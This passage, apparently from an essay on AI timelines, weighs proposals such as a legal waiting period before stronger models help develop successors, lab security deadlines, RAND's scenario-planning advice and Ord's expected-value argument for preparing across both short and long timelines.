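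But a pause in general release doesn't stop a company from using its new models in its own research, which is how AI would speed up AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, addresses this more directly by calling for a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Safety staff would then have a fixed amount of time whenever the model arrived. Whether 90 days is enough depends on the safeguards they would have to build, and the security improvements due in July 2027 suggest that some take much longer.

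If the November forecasts are right, July 2027 is no longer a cautious date for those improvements. Two of Lifland and colleagues' estimates for the superhuman researcher are July and September 2027, so Anthropic would finish its security work at about the median date. Under the readiness-date rule, finishing then makes sense only if being late is no worse than being early. Anthropic could set an earlier deadline, or decide which improvements it needs before it lets a stronger model do research. The second option is more useful if engineers can't work any faster.

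### Which timelines to prepare for

In an April 2026 RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues advise policymakers not to build a plan around one date, and to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". They compare AI to a war over Taiwan, which defense officials prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also warn against planning for comfortable futures that merely seem likely.

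The report gives examples of triggers that should lead governments to revise plans that assume a long timeline, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These indicators are useful and have fairly clear thresholds, but each needs someone responsible for it and a response prepared in advance. The second would also be hard for a government to observe, since the labs hold the data. Sarma and colleagues recommend that labs develop standard ways to measure this and perhaps share the results, though they acknowledge that competition makes labs reluctant.

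Their advice to let capability developments guide safety measures works best for measures that can be put in place quickly, though they also recommend contingency plans in case AGI arrives soon.

Ord argues more broadly that people should plan over the whole distribution of timelines, because experts disagree and most of them are individually very uncertain. His median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range from about 3 to 100 years away. He favors extra preparation for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready, but also wants people to take on slower projects, such as founding a research field. If such AI arrives in 2035, governments, leading companies and the balance of power in chip manufacturing may all have changed, and plans made for today's world may no longer fit.

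One of his examples is a book that takes five years to write, publish and have an effect. He gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. The calculation depends heavily on the forecast. By Lifland and colleagues' November figures, there is a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts within about 14 months, so an author might reasonably write a series of short papers instead.

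The main reply to Ord is that people should focus on the case where AI arrives soon, because their work can make more difference there. Few people will have prepared by then, so each person's work matters more than it would if AI arrived late and many others had time to help. Supporters of this view add that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while slow projects are often worthless if it comes early.

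Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early. Work that helps only in that case must be more than four times as valuable there as ordinary long-term work is in the other 80% of cases to have a higher expected value. That high threshold falls quickly if the work is also useful when AI arrives late. A project worth 3 units if AI arrives early and half a unit if it arrives late has an expected value of 1.0, compared with 0.8 for a long-term project worth 1 unit only if AI arrives late.

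The strongest form of the reply, that people should focus on short timelines whatever the odds, goes too far. If short timelines had a 1% chance, the same project would be worth only about 0.5, against 0.99 for the long-term one. Extra work also becomes less valuable as more people do it. Ord thinks people who work on AI safety may already give short timelines too much weight, while governments and universities give them too little. Some of his critics reply that even in AI safety, much research on policy and other non-technical problems assumes there will be years to use the results.

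The disagreement matters more to an individual than to a large lab, because a lab can assign some people to each case. To show it has done this, the lab would need to name a long-term project it has kept funding since November and a short-term safeguard it started earlier than its median forecast requires.
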